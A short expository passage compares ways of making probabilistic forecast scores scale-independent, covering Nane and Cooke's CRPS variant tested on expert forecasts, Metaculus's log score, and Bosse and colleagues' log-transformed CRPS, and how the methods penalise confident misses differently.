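Researchers also disagree about how to make probabilistic scores comparable. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke distinguish between rewarding honesty and rewarding quality, and propose a version of the CRPS that doesn't depend on the scale of the quantity. They tested it on 6,761 expert forecasts with known outcomes. Metaculus avoids dependence on units by using the log score, while Bosse and colleagues take logarithms before calculating the CRPS. All three methods prevent the largest quantities from dominating, but the penalty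 for a confident miss is far more severe under the log score than under a CRPS, so the choice of method can still change who wins.
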